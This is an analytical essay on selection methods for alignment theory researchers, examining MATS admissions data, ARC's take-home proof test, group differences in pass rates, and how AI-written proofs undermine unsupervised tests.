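A team that can observe only the people it hired would need more than 85. If it hired the top tenth of scorers, range restriction would shrink a correlation of 0.3 among applicants to about 0.13 among hires, and detecting that would take about 475 hires.

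*Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round* describes a round in which 66 people applied for two jobs at the Effective Altruism Foundation, a small charity. Staff afterwards compared scores on a mental ability test with the average of their other selection methods, but not with later performance. The correlation was 0.19 among six candidates for the research job and 0.79 among four for the operations job. Samples this small reveal little, since with four people a correlation of 0.79 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.7 to almost 1.

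### Admissions data from a fellowship

A fellowship with large cohorts can provide better evidence. The nearest evidence is a set of 31 short analyses, dated 10 May 2026, of who got into the MATS fellowship and how they did there (MATS, 2026). The set has no named author and its website is separate from the fellowship's own, so it may come from someone else with access to MATS's data.

MATS's official pages support part of it. MATS's *Summer 2026* gives the same cohort size, 120 fellows and 100 mentors. One of the analyses, MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, credits someone called Sanyu with reprocessing old applications, and MATS's staff profile *Sanyu Rajakumar* describes the person who runs admissions. These matches make it likely that the data are real, but they don't show that anyone at MATS checked or endorsed the conclusions.

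The work also shows signs of haste. The technical notes in MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* mention a type of instruction file that Anthropic's coding assistant uses, so an AI system probably did some of the work. That analysis includes 791 empirical-track applicants at the final stage, while another includes 638, perhaps because they define the stage differently. The figures are worth using, but they come from an internal draft that no outside reviewer has examined.

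Many of them are AUCs ("area under the curve"). An AUC is the chance that a randomly picked successful applicant has a higher score than a randomly picked unsuccessful one. Suppose two successful applicants scored 80 and 60, and three unsuccessful ones scored 70, 50 and 40. The successful applicant has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A score unrelated to success would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect one would give 1.

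### A coding test that predicted only admission

Applicants to three successive MATS cohorts took the same timed coding test, from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with whether they got in and, for those who did, how highly mentors rated their work.

| Cohort | Applicants | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | Correlation with mentors' ratings |
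|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 0.78 | 71 | 0.02 |

The test predicted admission fairly well, but this is partly circular because the scores were part of the selection process and reviewers probably looked at them. The analysis also gave a score of zero to applicants flagged for cheating, which would raise the AUC if few of them got in.

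Fellows who scored higher did no better. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation between score and performance of −0.09 across 198 fellows, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.23 to 0.05, so small sample sizes alone don't explain the result.

The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. According to a successful applicant's account, *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, MATS still used a coding test for its autumn 2026 cohort, but of a different kind, in which applicants wrote checks on a language model's output.

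### How selecting for several strengths can hide a useful test

These correlations are weaker evidence against the coding test than they seem. MATS didn't admit people on coding alone, so anyone who got in with a low score probably had some other strength.

Suppose coding skill raises an applicant's chance of doing good research by 10 percentage points, and good research ideas raise it by 20. A fellowship has equal numbers of four types of applicant and admits everyone with at least one of the two strengths:

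| Coding | Ideas | Chance of good research | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 60% | Yes |
| Strong | Weak | 40% | Yes |
| Weak | Strong | 50% | Yes |
| Weak | Weak | 30% | No |

Among all applicants, strong coders would do good research 50 percent of the time and weak coders 40 percent. Among those admitted, the figure is 50 percent for both, because the fellowship turned away the weak coders who had no other strengths to compensate. Coding skill still matters just as much, but the fellowship can't see this in its own records.

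Hiring only people who score well on a test shrinks the correlation between scores and later performance towards zero among those hired (range restriction). Selecting on several signals can also make the correlation negative, so that higher scores on a useful test appear to predict worse performance.

The MATS results show some sign of this. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment, which presumably means commitment to the programme's aims. The coding score's correlations with mission alignment were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts, or about −0.25 overall. Coding skill is unlikely to make anyone less committed, so a more natural explanation is that reviewers accepted weaker coders who seemed especially committed. The strongest coders who apply may also tend to be less interested in AI safety to begin with. The coding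 score's overall correlation with research execution, the rating closest to what an employer wants to know, was about −0.07.

*My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes an applicant who scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the scores that other applicants had posted online. But they had published a mathematics paper with a well-known co-author and had written a detailed research proposal for OpenAI's safety team, which took them on. The other eight mentors or groups they applied to turned them down.

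MATS has also advanced applicants for a single strength. In cohort 10, an overall score called the composite normally decided who reached the final stage. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* describes 14 applicants whose composites were too low but who reached that stage because of their coding scores. Mentors put five of them on their lists of people they wanted, but listed none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced on their composites.

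A rough model gives an idea of how much of a real relationship this kind of selection could hide. Suppose that:

- MATS admits the top tenth of applicants on a weighted sum of the coding score and everything else in the application.
- The two parts are unrelated among applicants.
- The weights give the coding score an AUC of about 0.75 for admission, as in the real data.
- The rest of the application correlates at 0.4 with mentors' ratings, which is a guess.

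| Coding test's correlation with ratings, all applicants | Same correlation, admitted fellows only |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | −0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.14 |

The pooled result of −0.09 falls between the first two rows. The top of its interval, 0.05, corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.2, so the coding test may be slightly useful. A correlation of 0.3 with the ratings seems unlikely unless the rest of the application predicts the ratings much better than the model assumes.

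*Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive* reports that applicants' interview scores had no clear relationship with how involved they later became in the student group. The samples were tiny, and in one term the 95 percent interval ran from −0.75 to 0.5. One reader objected that scores can be useful for selection even if they don't predict outcomes among the people selected, just as height doesn't predict pay among professional basketball players but teams are still right to choose tall people. The organisers replied that in some terms they had accepted most of the people they interviewed, so selection couldn't have hidden much of a relationship. For the next round they admitted everyone they interviewed, which removes the problem of selection among interviewees. A fellowship with hundreds of applicants per cohort can't do that, but it could admit a few low scorers at random.

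### Noisy ratings and what did predict them

The coding test might also have failed because mentors' ratings are a poor measure of research. The ratings depend a lot on luck, since each fellow spends ten weeks on one problem with one mentor. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* also finds that a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the four ratings. If all four are equally related, any two have a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression in one area raises the ratings in the others. But some fellows may be good at everything, and ratings from a single mentor can't distinguish between the two explanations.

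Mentors' ratings hardly agree with other measures of success. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers grade it. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the grades have correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 with mentors' ratings in cohorts 7, 8 and 9, and almost none with whether the fellow later published. Either at least one of these measures is very noisy or they capture different things. An employer checking whether a test predicts success will get different answers depending on which measure it uses.

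Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because another part of the application did predict the ratings. For cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers scored each application for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. Together, these four scores explained 16 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 8 and 18 percent in cohort 9. The standard adjustment for what any four scores would explain by chance reduces both figures to about 12 percent, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.35. As an automated alternative, a language model counted the skills and topics in each application at three levels of expertise. After the same adjustment, these counts explained about 1 percent of the variation.

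MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* fits the same pattern. It combines the coding score, education, counts of skills and, in cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' scores. Together, these explain 8 percent of the variation in ratings in cohort 7, 34 percent in cohort 8 and 26 percent in cohort 9. (The text gives "less than 25 percent" for all three, which contradicts the table.) Adjusting for the number of features, five in cohort 7 and nine in the others, reduces the figures to roughly 0, 23 and 12 percent.

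MATS could partly predict how mentors would rate someone from a careful reading of that person's record, but hardly at all from a timed test. This is weak support for employers' practice of reading a candidate's existing work. The samples are small, and part of the link may exist because enthusiasm for AI safety impressed both reviewers and mentors.

Publications are a more objective outcome than ratings, but the evidence on them is thinner. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for predicting which fellows later published. The analysis tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, and one model used only 21 fellows. With many features and so few people, a model can achieve a good AUC by fitting coincidences. In cohorts 8 and 9, the most useful feature was the reviewers' score for earlier publications. Fellows in cohort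 9 also had only about six months to publish, and few did.

### A test of research judgement

Cohort 10 provides data on an exercise closer to what theory employers want to measure, in which applicants read about a fictional research direction involving nanobots and assessed it. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* describes a version of this test used for the next cohort, which took about an hour and a half and involved coming up with hypotheses and deciding which follow-up work to do first.

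MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants. The test had an AUC of 0.63 for predicting whether an applicant would be ranked, meaning placed on at least one mentor's list of preferred applicants. Mentors ranked 47 percent of applicants whose answers exceeded expectations and 12 percent of those whose answers fell below them.

The composite did about as well for the same applicants, with an AUC of 0.62. It is a weighted average of a language model's scores of each application for research skills (50 percent), technical skills (35 percent) and soft skills (15 percent). The exercise and the composite were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so using both should help. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that adding the exercise raises the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, although the interval for the gain just includes zero.

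This is encouraging for anyone who wants to test research judgement, but it has the same weakness as the coding test's success in predicting admission. Mentors seem to have known the results when they ranked applicants, and a ranking is only their forecast of who will do well. The coding test also predicted rankings in this cohort, with an AUC of 0.61. The analysis was done before the summer programme, so it has no ratings of the fellows, and nobody yet knows whether the judgement exercise will predict performance better than the coding test did.

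Neither the composite nor the coding test clearly predicted scores on an outside test. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly ran a group of mentors in cohort 10 and gave its applicants a five-hour take-home test in research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and the take-home scores of the 87 people who completed the test, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The coding test's correlation with the take-home scores was slightly higher, at 0.15, but its interval also includes zero.

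All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection. In the whole empirical pool, the composite had an AUC of 0.82 for being ranked, but among those who reached the final stage it was 0.68. The higher figure is inflated because applicants who failed the composite's own cut-off had almost no chance of being ranked, while the lower one covers a narrower range of people. The take-home takers were a still narrower group. The take-home is also just another test, so even a high correlation would have shown only that the two tests agreed, not that either predicts research.

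### From coding to proof

Nearly all of these results concern the empirical track, where fellows run experiments and write a lot of code. The coding and judgement tests in the autumn 2026 round were for that track only.

A coding test predicted performance badly even in a programme where most people write code, which is somewhat discouraging for puzzle tests. Many fellows may already have coded well enough that extra skill made little difference. Mathematics could be different if theorists often work at the limit of their ability. The olympiad results support this possibility, since each extra point was associated with more publications even among exceptional competitors.

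MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* provides the nearest MATS figure on mathematical skill. The official composite gives mathematics 7 percent of the weight. A model fitted to mentors' choices among 480 applicants gave it 23 percent and gave machine learning engineering none. Even mentors of mostly empirical work seem to value mathematics more than the official weight reflects. But the language model inferred these mathematics scores from people's applications, and nobody has compared them with fellows' later ratings. In the outside take-home, applicants with higher mathematics scores did slightly worse (−0.17), which could easily be chance.

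For applicants interested in theory, the analysis has only headcounts. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these for cohort 10:

| Stage | Theory track | All tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 687 | 2,203 |
| Passed the first screen | 600 | 1,991 |
| Reached the final stage | 229 | 804 |
| Ranked by a mentor | 75 | 189 |
| Received an offer | 36 | 126 |

The theory track made offers to 36 applicants, about 5 percent, which is close to the rate for all applicants. But applicants could choose several tracks and were counted once in each. The empirical track made another 107 offers, for a total of 143, yet only 126 people received one. At least 17 people were therefore counted in both tracks, and any of them may have joined an empirical project. *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* is by an applicant who chose both tracks for the following cohort and ended up with OpenAI's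 safety team.

The headcounts show that selection was strict, but they include no test scores or ratings, so they can't show whether MATS chose the right people. Even if all 36 had been theorists, taken the same proof test and received a rating, a study of the cohort would have had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between scores and ratings.

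## Which candidates do these methods favour, and which do they exclude?

The headcounts for the MATS theory track don't separate mathematicians from philosophers, so we can't tell from them which kinds of theorist got through. Job advertisements do indicate whom employers expect to hire. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reports that most of its successful candidates have a strong theoretical background, in a field such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience of machine learning helps but is optional, and newcomers can learn the particular areas of mathematics they need as they go.

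Dovetail looks for mathematical maturity and considers anyone from a keen undergraduate to a postdoctoral researcher. Its work has drawn on probability, information theory and dynamical systems (how things change over time under fixed rules). MATS gives more weight to evidence that a fellow can do hard formal work than to their subject, and its strong theory candidates have also come from formal philosophy and economic theory. A logician from a philosophy department who has never studied combinatorics could be an excellent applicant to MATS but get an average score on a puzzle test.

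### Whom a mathematics test would lose

Abram Demski is the MATS mentor who judges fit as roughly philosophical skill times mathematical skill. Some invented scores show what is at stake.

Suppose 100 people apply to an employer who measures fit by multiplying each applicant's scores in two skills, one of which is mathematics. Scores run from 1 to 10, and every combination occurs once. The ten best fits have products between 70 and 100. The employer first tests only mathematics, then judges both skills among those who pass and picks the best ten.

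| Applicants who pass the mathematics stage | How many of the ten best fits pass | Average fit of the ten the employer picks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 80.5 |
| 30 | 9 | 79.9 |
| 20 | 7 | 76.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 55.0 |

A lenient first stage does no damage, but one that passes only 20 candidates excludes three of the best ten, all stronger at philosophy than at mathematics. The employer would barely notice, because the average fit falls by only about 6 percent.

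The damage is worse if applicants have specialised. Suppose there are ten applicants whose two scores add up to 11, so that the best mathematician is the worst philosopher. The best fits are now the two people in the middle, who score 5 and 6 and have a product of 30. An employer who let through only the three best mathematicians would get products of 10, 18 and 24. Their average is about 17, which is lower than the average of 22 expected from three applicants chosen at random.

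Real applicants probably fall somewhere between these two examples. Demski doesn't apply his rule literally, since MATS also quotes him as saying that someone with excellent philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could be an OK fit. The balance of skills needed also differs between employers, and philosophical skill probably matters less at ARC when a newcomer joins a project that colleagues have already turned into mathematics. Even so, the examples support setting a low pass mark on any test of mathematics alone and following it soon after with a task such as proposing and criticising a definition.

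### The backgrounds of ARC's team

The Alignment Research Center lists its five full-time researchers by name only, so the backgrounds below come from Christiano's website, MATS's profiles of Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Wilson Wu, and the physicist Mike Winer's *Curriculum Vitae*.

| Researcher | Stated training | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Doctorate in statistical learning theory, Berkeley | OpenAI; US government AI institute |
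| Jacob Hilton | Doctorate in set theory, Leeds | OpenAI |
| Victor Lecomte | Doctorate at Stanford, with research in computational complexity | Theoretical computer science |
| Mike Winer | Doctorate in physics, Maryland | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton |
| Wilson Wu | None stated | Other mathematical approaches to explaining neural networks |

(MATS still describes Hilton as ARC's executive director, but ARC's own page now gives that title to Christiano.)

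None of the five people in the table has a stated background in philosophy or economics. ARC's tests may have excluded such candidates, but it is also possible that hardly any applied, or that the work requires the training these five have.

We can't tell which from the table. If one applicant in 20 was a philosopher and ARC selected people fairly, there would still be a 77 percent chance (0.95⁵) that none of five researchers was a philosopher. If ARC had rejected every philosopher, the chance would be 100 percent. The lack of philosophers on the team is therefore very weak evidence that the test excludes them.

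At most three of the five joined ARC through the take-home test. Christiano founded ARC, and Hilton already had a permanent post there when ARC advertised the test in 2023. Lecomte first visited in the summer of 2022, before that advertisement, but he may have taken the test later.

### Contest training

Winer won a silver medal at the International Physics Olympiad in 2014 and later spent five years coaching the US team. The coaches wrote exams, gave lectures and prepared students for the international contest. His coaching work is a reminder that some students get years of expert help with hard timed problems while others get none, though one medallist on ARC's team of five is no evidence that its methods favour Olympiad medallists.

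This help seems to matter. *Do Schools Matter for High Math Achievement* (Ellison and Swanson, 2016) compared how many top scorers different US high schools produced in a national mathematics contest. Schools that looked alike had very different results, and a few produced far more top scorers than expected. Further analyses suggested that differences between the students were not the main reason. The study covered teenagers, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts, but someone who learned at 16 to look for something to count twice will probably still think of it at 26.

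The effect on hiring depends on the pass mark. Suppose two groups would do equally good research, but one has practised this type of puzzle and scores half a standard deviation higher as a result. If scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, the pass rates are:

| Practised group | Unpractised group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

A practised applicant is about 1.6 times as likely to pass as an unpractised one when the pass mark is lenient, and about three times as likely when it is very strict. This is an argument against making ARC's test much harder, even though the olympiad data suggest that the hardest problems reveal most about the strongest people. An employer could base the pass mark on the easier questions and add a hard one to help rank those who pass.

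Employers can also give candidates a more equal chance to practise. People can improve at work samples and job knowledge tests through study, which Sackett, Zhang and colleagues count as an advantage because employers can then give rejected candidates useful advice. Publishing two old questions with model answers would take ARC almost no effort and would most help people who have never seen a test like this. Applicants with demanding jobs would still have less time to study the questions.

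### Time pressure and gender

*Gender Differences in Repeated Competition* (Cotton, McIntyre and Price, 2013) compared boys and girls in mathematics contests. The contests had five rounds and took place in 24 elementary schools (*Gender gap disappears in school math competitions, study shows*, 2013). Boys did better than girls of similar ability only in the first round, and girls did better in some later rounds. The first-round gap came mainly from weaker boys doing better, and stronger girls doing worse, than expected. It disappeared when the researchers reduced the time pressure or changed the task. According to an earlier version of the study, *The Gender Gap Cracks Under Pressure*, the boys' advantage didn't return after a two-week break either.

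*Competitive Pressure Widens the Gender Gap in Performance* (2016) found the opposite pattern over time among older pupils, aged 10 to 16, in a contest that eliminated some of them after the first stage. The girls had better mathematics grades at school than the boys but did worse in the contest. Among pupils who took part in both stages, the gap was larger in the second. The paper attributes the increase to stronger competition, after ruling out selection, discrimination and different reactions to harder questions.

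The two results may be consistent, since five similar rounds let everyone get used to the format, while an elimination contest raises the stakes just as people are settling in. Hiring at ARC is more like the elimination contest, because each stage eliminates candidates and the last decides who gets the job. But candidates take the first test alone at home.

Adults may respond similarly. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Under Pressure*, Shurchkov (2010) found that women did worse than men in a high-pressure mathematical tournament. In a low-pressure verbal task, they performed much better and were more willing to compete. The two tasks differ in both subject and pressure, so the comparison doesn't show how much a longer time limit would help on a mathematics test.

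A strict pass mark can also affect the ratio of men to women who pass. Niederle and Vesterlund (2010), in *Explaining the Gender Gap in Math Test Scores*, point out that boys' scores are only slightly higher on average and slightly more spread out than girls', yet many more boys than girls get very high scores. Suppose the boys' average is a tenth of a standard deviation higher and their scores are 10 percent more spread out. Among people at least one standard deviation above the girls' average, there are 1.3 boys for every girl. At three standard deviations, there are about three boys for every girl. The scores themselves may partly reflect reactions to competition.

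School seems to matter at this level as well. Ellison and Swanson, in *The Gender Gap in Secondary School Mathematics at High Achievement Levels*, find that the gap widens sharply among the very highest scorers, and that the top girls in the US come from very few elite schools. They infer that almost all the girls who could reach this level don't. Ambitious families may choose those schools, which would weaken the inference somewhat, but it is hard to believe that nearly every very able girl attends one.

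The studies give ARC good reason to compare men's and women's scores, and to check whether any gap shrinks with more time. They don't show that ARC's test puts women at a disadvantage. Its candidates are adults who chose a mathematical career, the questions are easier than an olympiad's, and three hours may be plenty for most candidates.

### Group differences in ordinary hiring

Psychologists have studied racial differences in selection scores for longer, mainly in the United States. Sackett and colleagues list each method's validity and the average gap between Black and White people's scores on it. The gap is largest for cognitive ability tests, so it is smaller for work samples, although a task that demands a lot of abstract reasoning may produce a gap nearly as large.

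Employers used to face a choice between reducing the gap and predicting performance well, because cognitive ability also seemed to be the best predictor. Removing it from a set of six methods would have lowered their combined validity by 0.20 under the old estimates, compared with 0.05 under the revised ones. Sackett and colleagues conclude that employers can often find an equally valid set of methods with smaller differences between groups. For ARC, this would mean giving the puzzles less weight than the onsite day and the trial, if it runs those stages well.

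These figures are a poor guide to the gap among ARC's applicants, which could be larger, smaller or reversed. The figures come from ordinary jobs in one country, and some come from people who already had the job. ARC's applicants come from many countries, and most have already passed through selective degree courses.

### Who can take ten weeks off

A candidate may do well on every test and still be unable to accept a trial. A doctoral student with a free summer and a programmer who earns $100,000 a year would both get about $35,000, the earlier estimate, for ten weeks at ARC. The student goes back to university in the autumn whatever happens. The programmer gives up about $19,000 in salary, and loses another $25,000 if ARC doesn't keep them and they need three months to find another job. In that case, they end up about $9,000 worse off than if they had kept their job.

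If ARC keeps a third to a half of its visitors, as it forecasts, the programmer roughly breaks even on average. Someone with savings might accept that, but someone with rent to pay and no savings has to plan for not being kept on. Someone who is out of work and needs a job, as Arthur Milchior did when he applied to MIRI, faces a different problem, because a ten-week post pays the bills only until it ends.

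The programmes' dates also favour some candidates. Lecomte was a doctoral student at Stanford when he visited ARC, and a summer visit fits easily around a doctorate. ARC's dates are flexible, but the autumn 2026 fellowship at MATS runs from 28 September to 4 December, during most universities' first term, so students and lecturers would need leave to attend. Dovetail accepted applications until 17 May 2026 for posts that had to begin by 1 June, so an employee who had to give a month's notice would have had to apply weeks before the deadline to start on time. But Dovetail's fellows work remotely and can work half-time, so some could keep another job.

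Location excludes more people outright. Dovetail's grant required its 2026 fellows to live in the UK and already have the right to work there. The Alignment Research Center prefers people who can work full-time from its office in Berkeley, but will discuss remote or part-time work in some circumstances. It can sponsor visas and is exempt from the annual limit on H-1B visas, which are common for skilled workers in the US. That helps with a permanent job, but a foreign candidate, especially one with a family, may hesitate to move countries for a trial that might not lead to a job.

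Foreign candidates may also face smaller disadvantages earlier in the process. ARC pays candidates for their time only "when this is logistically possible", and doesn't explain when it isn't. Difficulty sending payments abroad and visa rules that forbid paid work are plausible obstacles. If those are the usual reasons, foreign candidates are the least likely to be paid, even though the process takes them the longest because they also have to travel to the onsite day.

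### The alternative to a test

Without tests and trials, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would have to rely more on papers, degrees and recommendations, which also exclude people. ARC expected to reserve direct offers of permanent jobs for people with a "legible research track-record", while its test and its temporary posts were open to people with no research record. If markers don't know candidates' names, a supervisor's reputation can't influence them.

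The olympiad study gives some support to this defence, since competitors from low-income countries later published less than others with the same scores. If this was because they lacked opportunities, an employer who ranks people by publications will overlook some who could have done as well as the others had they lived elsewhere. A test score might help the employer notice them.

It is unclear how often tests help outsiders get hired in alignment theory. At least four of ARC's five researchers have doctorates, and two had worked at OpenAI, so most of the team probably had impressive CVs. A test can help outsiders only if ARC lets a high score outweigh a thin research record.

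### Bias or a fair requirement

In the usual statistical sense, a test is biased against a group if members of that group go on to do better than other people with the same score, so a difference in pass rates between two groups doesn't prove that a test is unfair.

Suppose philosophers score half a standard deviation lower than mathematicians on ARC's test, and that within each group the scores correlate at 0.3 with later research. The expected difference in research is then 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15 standard deviations:

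- If the two groups turn out to do equally good research, philosophers do 0.15 standard deviations better than mathematicians with the same score. The test is biased against them.
- If mathematicians do research that is 0.15 standard deviations better on average, people with equal scores do equally well. The test is unbiased, and the gap reflects a skill that the job needs.
- If mathematicians are ahead by more than that, the test is too generous to philosophers.

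An unbiased test can still exclude many good people. In the second case, a pass mark that 20 percent of mathematicians reach would admit only 9 percent of philosophers, although 16 percent of philosophers would do research as good as that of the top 20 percent of mathematicians. This gap arises because a test with a validity of 0.3 does not measure most of what makes a good researcher, and philosophers, who score lower, have fewer chances to show their other strengths. A second stage that measures those strengths would help only the philosophers who reach it.

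To find out which case applies, an employer would need the scores, backgrounds and later research of people in both groups, including some with low scores. Detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between people with equal scores, at the 80 percent standard used earlier, would take about 630 people in each group, far more theorists than these organisations employ.

Comparing pass rates takes much smaller samples. About 160 applicants in each group would be enough to detect a difference between pass rates of 20 and 9 percent. The MATS theory track had 687 applicants in a single cohort, so MATS could probably learn where mathematicians, physicists and philosophers drop out, if enough of each apply. Changing the test could show why. An employer could record what each candidate had written after three hours, allow three more, and mark both versions. It could also give half of the candidates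 sample questions a week in advance. If philosophers caught up with extra time or sample questions, the original gap was partly due to speed or familiarity, which matter little in a job where people spend months on a problem. If they remained behind on a task that defined every term and left plenty of time, they would probably find the job's mathematics harder too.

Employers can investigate practical barriers by asking people why they declined a trial or withdrew. ARC would learn more about its trial from five answers that mention childcare or a visa than from the scores of everyone who accepted. Dovetail doesn't need to investigate its residence rule, which comes from the grant and has nothing to do with ability. It could drop the rule only if it had funding with different conditions.

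## What does a take-home proof show when AI can write it?

Comparing how many mathematicians and philosophers pass a test is useful only if they wrote the answers themselves. Candidates took the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) test at home, unsupervised, and ARC's staff described the questions as generally easier than olympiad problems. According to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, one of the company's general-purpose models scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a gold-medal score. The human competitors in Agarwal and Gaule's study averaged 16.

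### AI on unpublished research problems

First Proof, a non-profit project run by mathematicians, gives AI systems a harder test by using problems that researchers have solved but not yet published, so no system can find the answers online.

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten of these problems around the start of June. Each problem had a human proof of at most eight pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then graded the anonymised answers, with at least two experts for each answer. The possible grades were essentially flawless, minor revisions needed, major revisions needed, and rejected. Seven of the ten problems had at least one answer in the top two grades.

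Most of these problems are far harder than anything in a three-hour test. Contributors had worked on one for four to five months, and another contributor thought his would take a strong graduate student two or three weeks. One of the quickest took an afternoon. Its contributors spent two or three hours trying to prove a statement, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately.

First Proof (2026) ran the test again in October with ten new problems, whose human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. Three of the five entrants were harnesses from outside teams, which are programs that call AI models many times and check their work. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) tests another system on the same problems and also lists the scores of MerLean and Siege.

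| System | Solved in June | Solved in October | Cost in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (harness) | 7 | 9 | $1,888 |
| OpenAI's best public model, alone | 5 | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean (harness) | Not entered | 4 | Not given |
| Siege (from Anthropic) | Not entered | 3, with 5 declined | Not given |
| Humanize (harness for a freely downloadable model) | Not entered | 0 | About $2,000 |

The problems differed between the two rounds, so the gain of two is only a rough measure of progress. But each October problem was solved by at least one system, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $3.60 a problem.

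First Proof tests only systems that use publicly available models, so a job candidate could use the same ones. The candidate may not need much training. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a challenge with ten research-level number theory problems, in which amateur mathematicians submitted some of the complete proofs.

A correct answer to an unsupervised puzzle that is easier than an olympiad problem is therefore very weak evidence that the candidate can solve such puzzles. A poor answer suggests that the candidate didn't use a strong AI system, perhaps because they followed the rules, so an employer who rejects the lowest scorers may be rejecting some of its most honest applicants.

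A small amount of undetected AI use can make a take-home test much less useful. Suppose 100 people take a test with a validity of 0.3, and the employer passes the top 20. If everyone works alone, those who pass will on average be about 0.42 standard deviations better at research than the average applicant. If ten average researchers instead hand in perfect AI-written answers, they take half of the places, and the advantage falls to 0.26. If 20 do so, the advantage disappears. But if the employer passes 50 people, ten AI-written tests reduce the advantage only from 0.24 to 0.21, which is another reason to set a low pass mark on a take-home test.

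Markers may not be able to recognise an AI-written answer to the six-point problem. The problem has no step so hard that a strong system would need to gloss over it, and a candidate can rewrite the answer in their own words. The referees in June did notice signs of AI writing, but on problems that were hard for the systems. The AI answers often explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes by calling them "standard arguments". One answer included proofs of statements that no mathematician would have bothered to prove.

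### What happened in a MATS exercise

The research-judgement exercise at MATS, whose modest success in predicting mentors' choices an earlier section describes, provides the only direct figures on AI misuse in selection for this field. MATS flagged 24 of the 393 applicants who took it for misusing AI tools. (The figures come from the same unsigned, unreviewed set of analyses as before.)

| Group | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by a mentor |
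|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Met expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for AI misuse | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The flagged applicants scored as well as the best group, but mentors ranked them no more often than the worst group. The analysis concludes that mentors discounted the score when they saw evidence of misuse. That seems right, although 12 percent is only three people.

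The mentors apparently knew about the flags, so this doesn't show that mentors can recognize AI-written answers. If they had ranked these 24 people at the same rate as others with similar scores, they would have ranked about 11.

We also can't tell from the figures how many people used AI without getting caught. If MATS caught half of them, another 24 are in the other four groups. If it caught one in five, another 96 are, or about a quarter of everyone it didn't flag. We can't assume the uncaught users scored 64 on average either, because a suspiciously polished answer is more likely to be checked. The scores are compatible both with no undetected use and with AI having written most of the answers in the top group.

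MATS could learn more by giving a random sample of applicants a second, supervised version of the exercise. If some applicants' scores fell much further than most, undetected help would be one plausible reason and nerves another.

### Ways to change the test

ARC's current hiring page has no rule about AI. Its 2023 process included a day onsite, so it could have given the puzzles there. Under supervision, a score would again measure how well someone finds and writes proofs unaided, but ARC could no longer test hundreds of people cheaply. As a compromise, ARC could keep an easy take-home test and give a similar problem to everyone who passes, to be solved onsite in half an hour. Some people do worse when watched, so ARC should talk with anyone who does badly onsite before rejecting them.

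In an oral defence, candidates explain and extend what they handed in. For the six-point problem, an interviewer could ask the candidate to apply the angle argument to seven points. Each point then has six lines and at most 3 × 3 = 9 mixed angles, so the drawing has at most 63. Each triangle with both colours has two mixed angles, so at most 31 of the 35 triangles have both colours, and at least four have only one.

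A more revealing question is why the proof fails for three colours and six points. A triangle with three different colours has three mixed angles instead of two. Each point can have up to eight mixed angles, which makes 48 in all. The argument then shows only that at most 24 triangles have more than one colour, but there are only 20 triangles. A candidate who copied the two-colour proof without following it would probably get stuck on this question.

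An oral defence measures understanding more than discovery. Someone who got a proof from an AI system and studied it for an evening might do as well as someone who found it. Whether that is a problem depends on what the employer wants. A recent case shows that someone can find a proof with AI before understanding all of it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), specialists certified within a day that it was correct. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account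 of them "might make zero sense", so at that point he would have failed an oral defence of the crucial steps.

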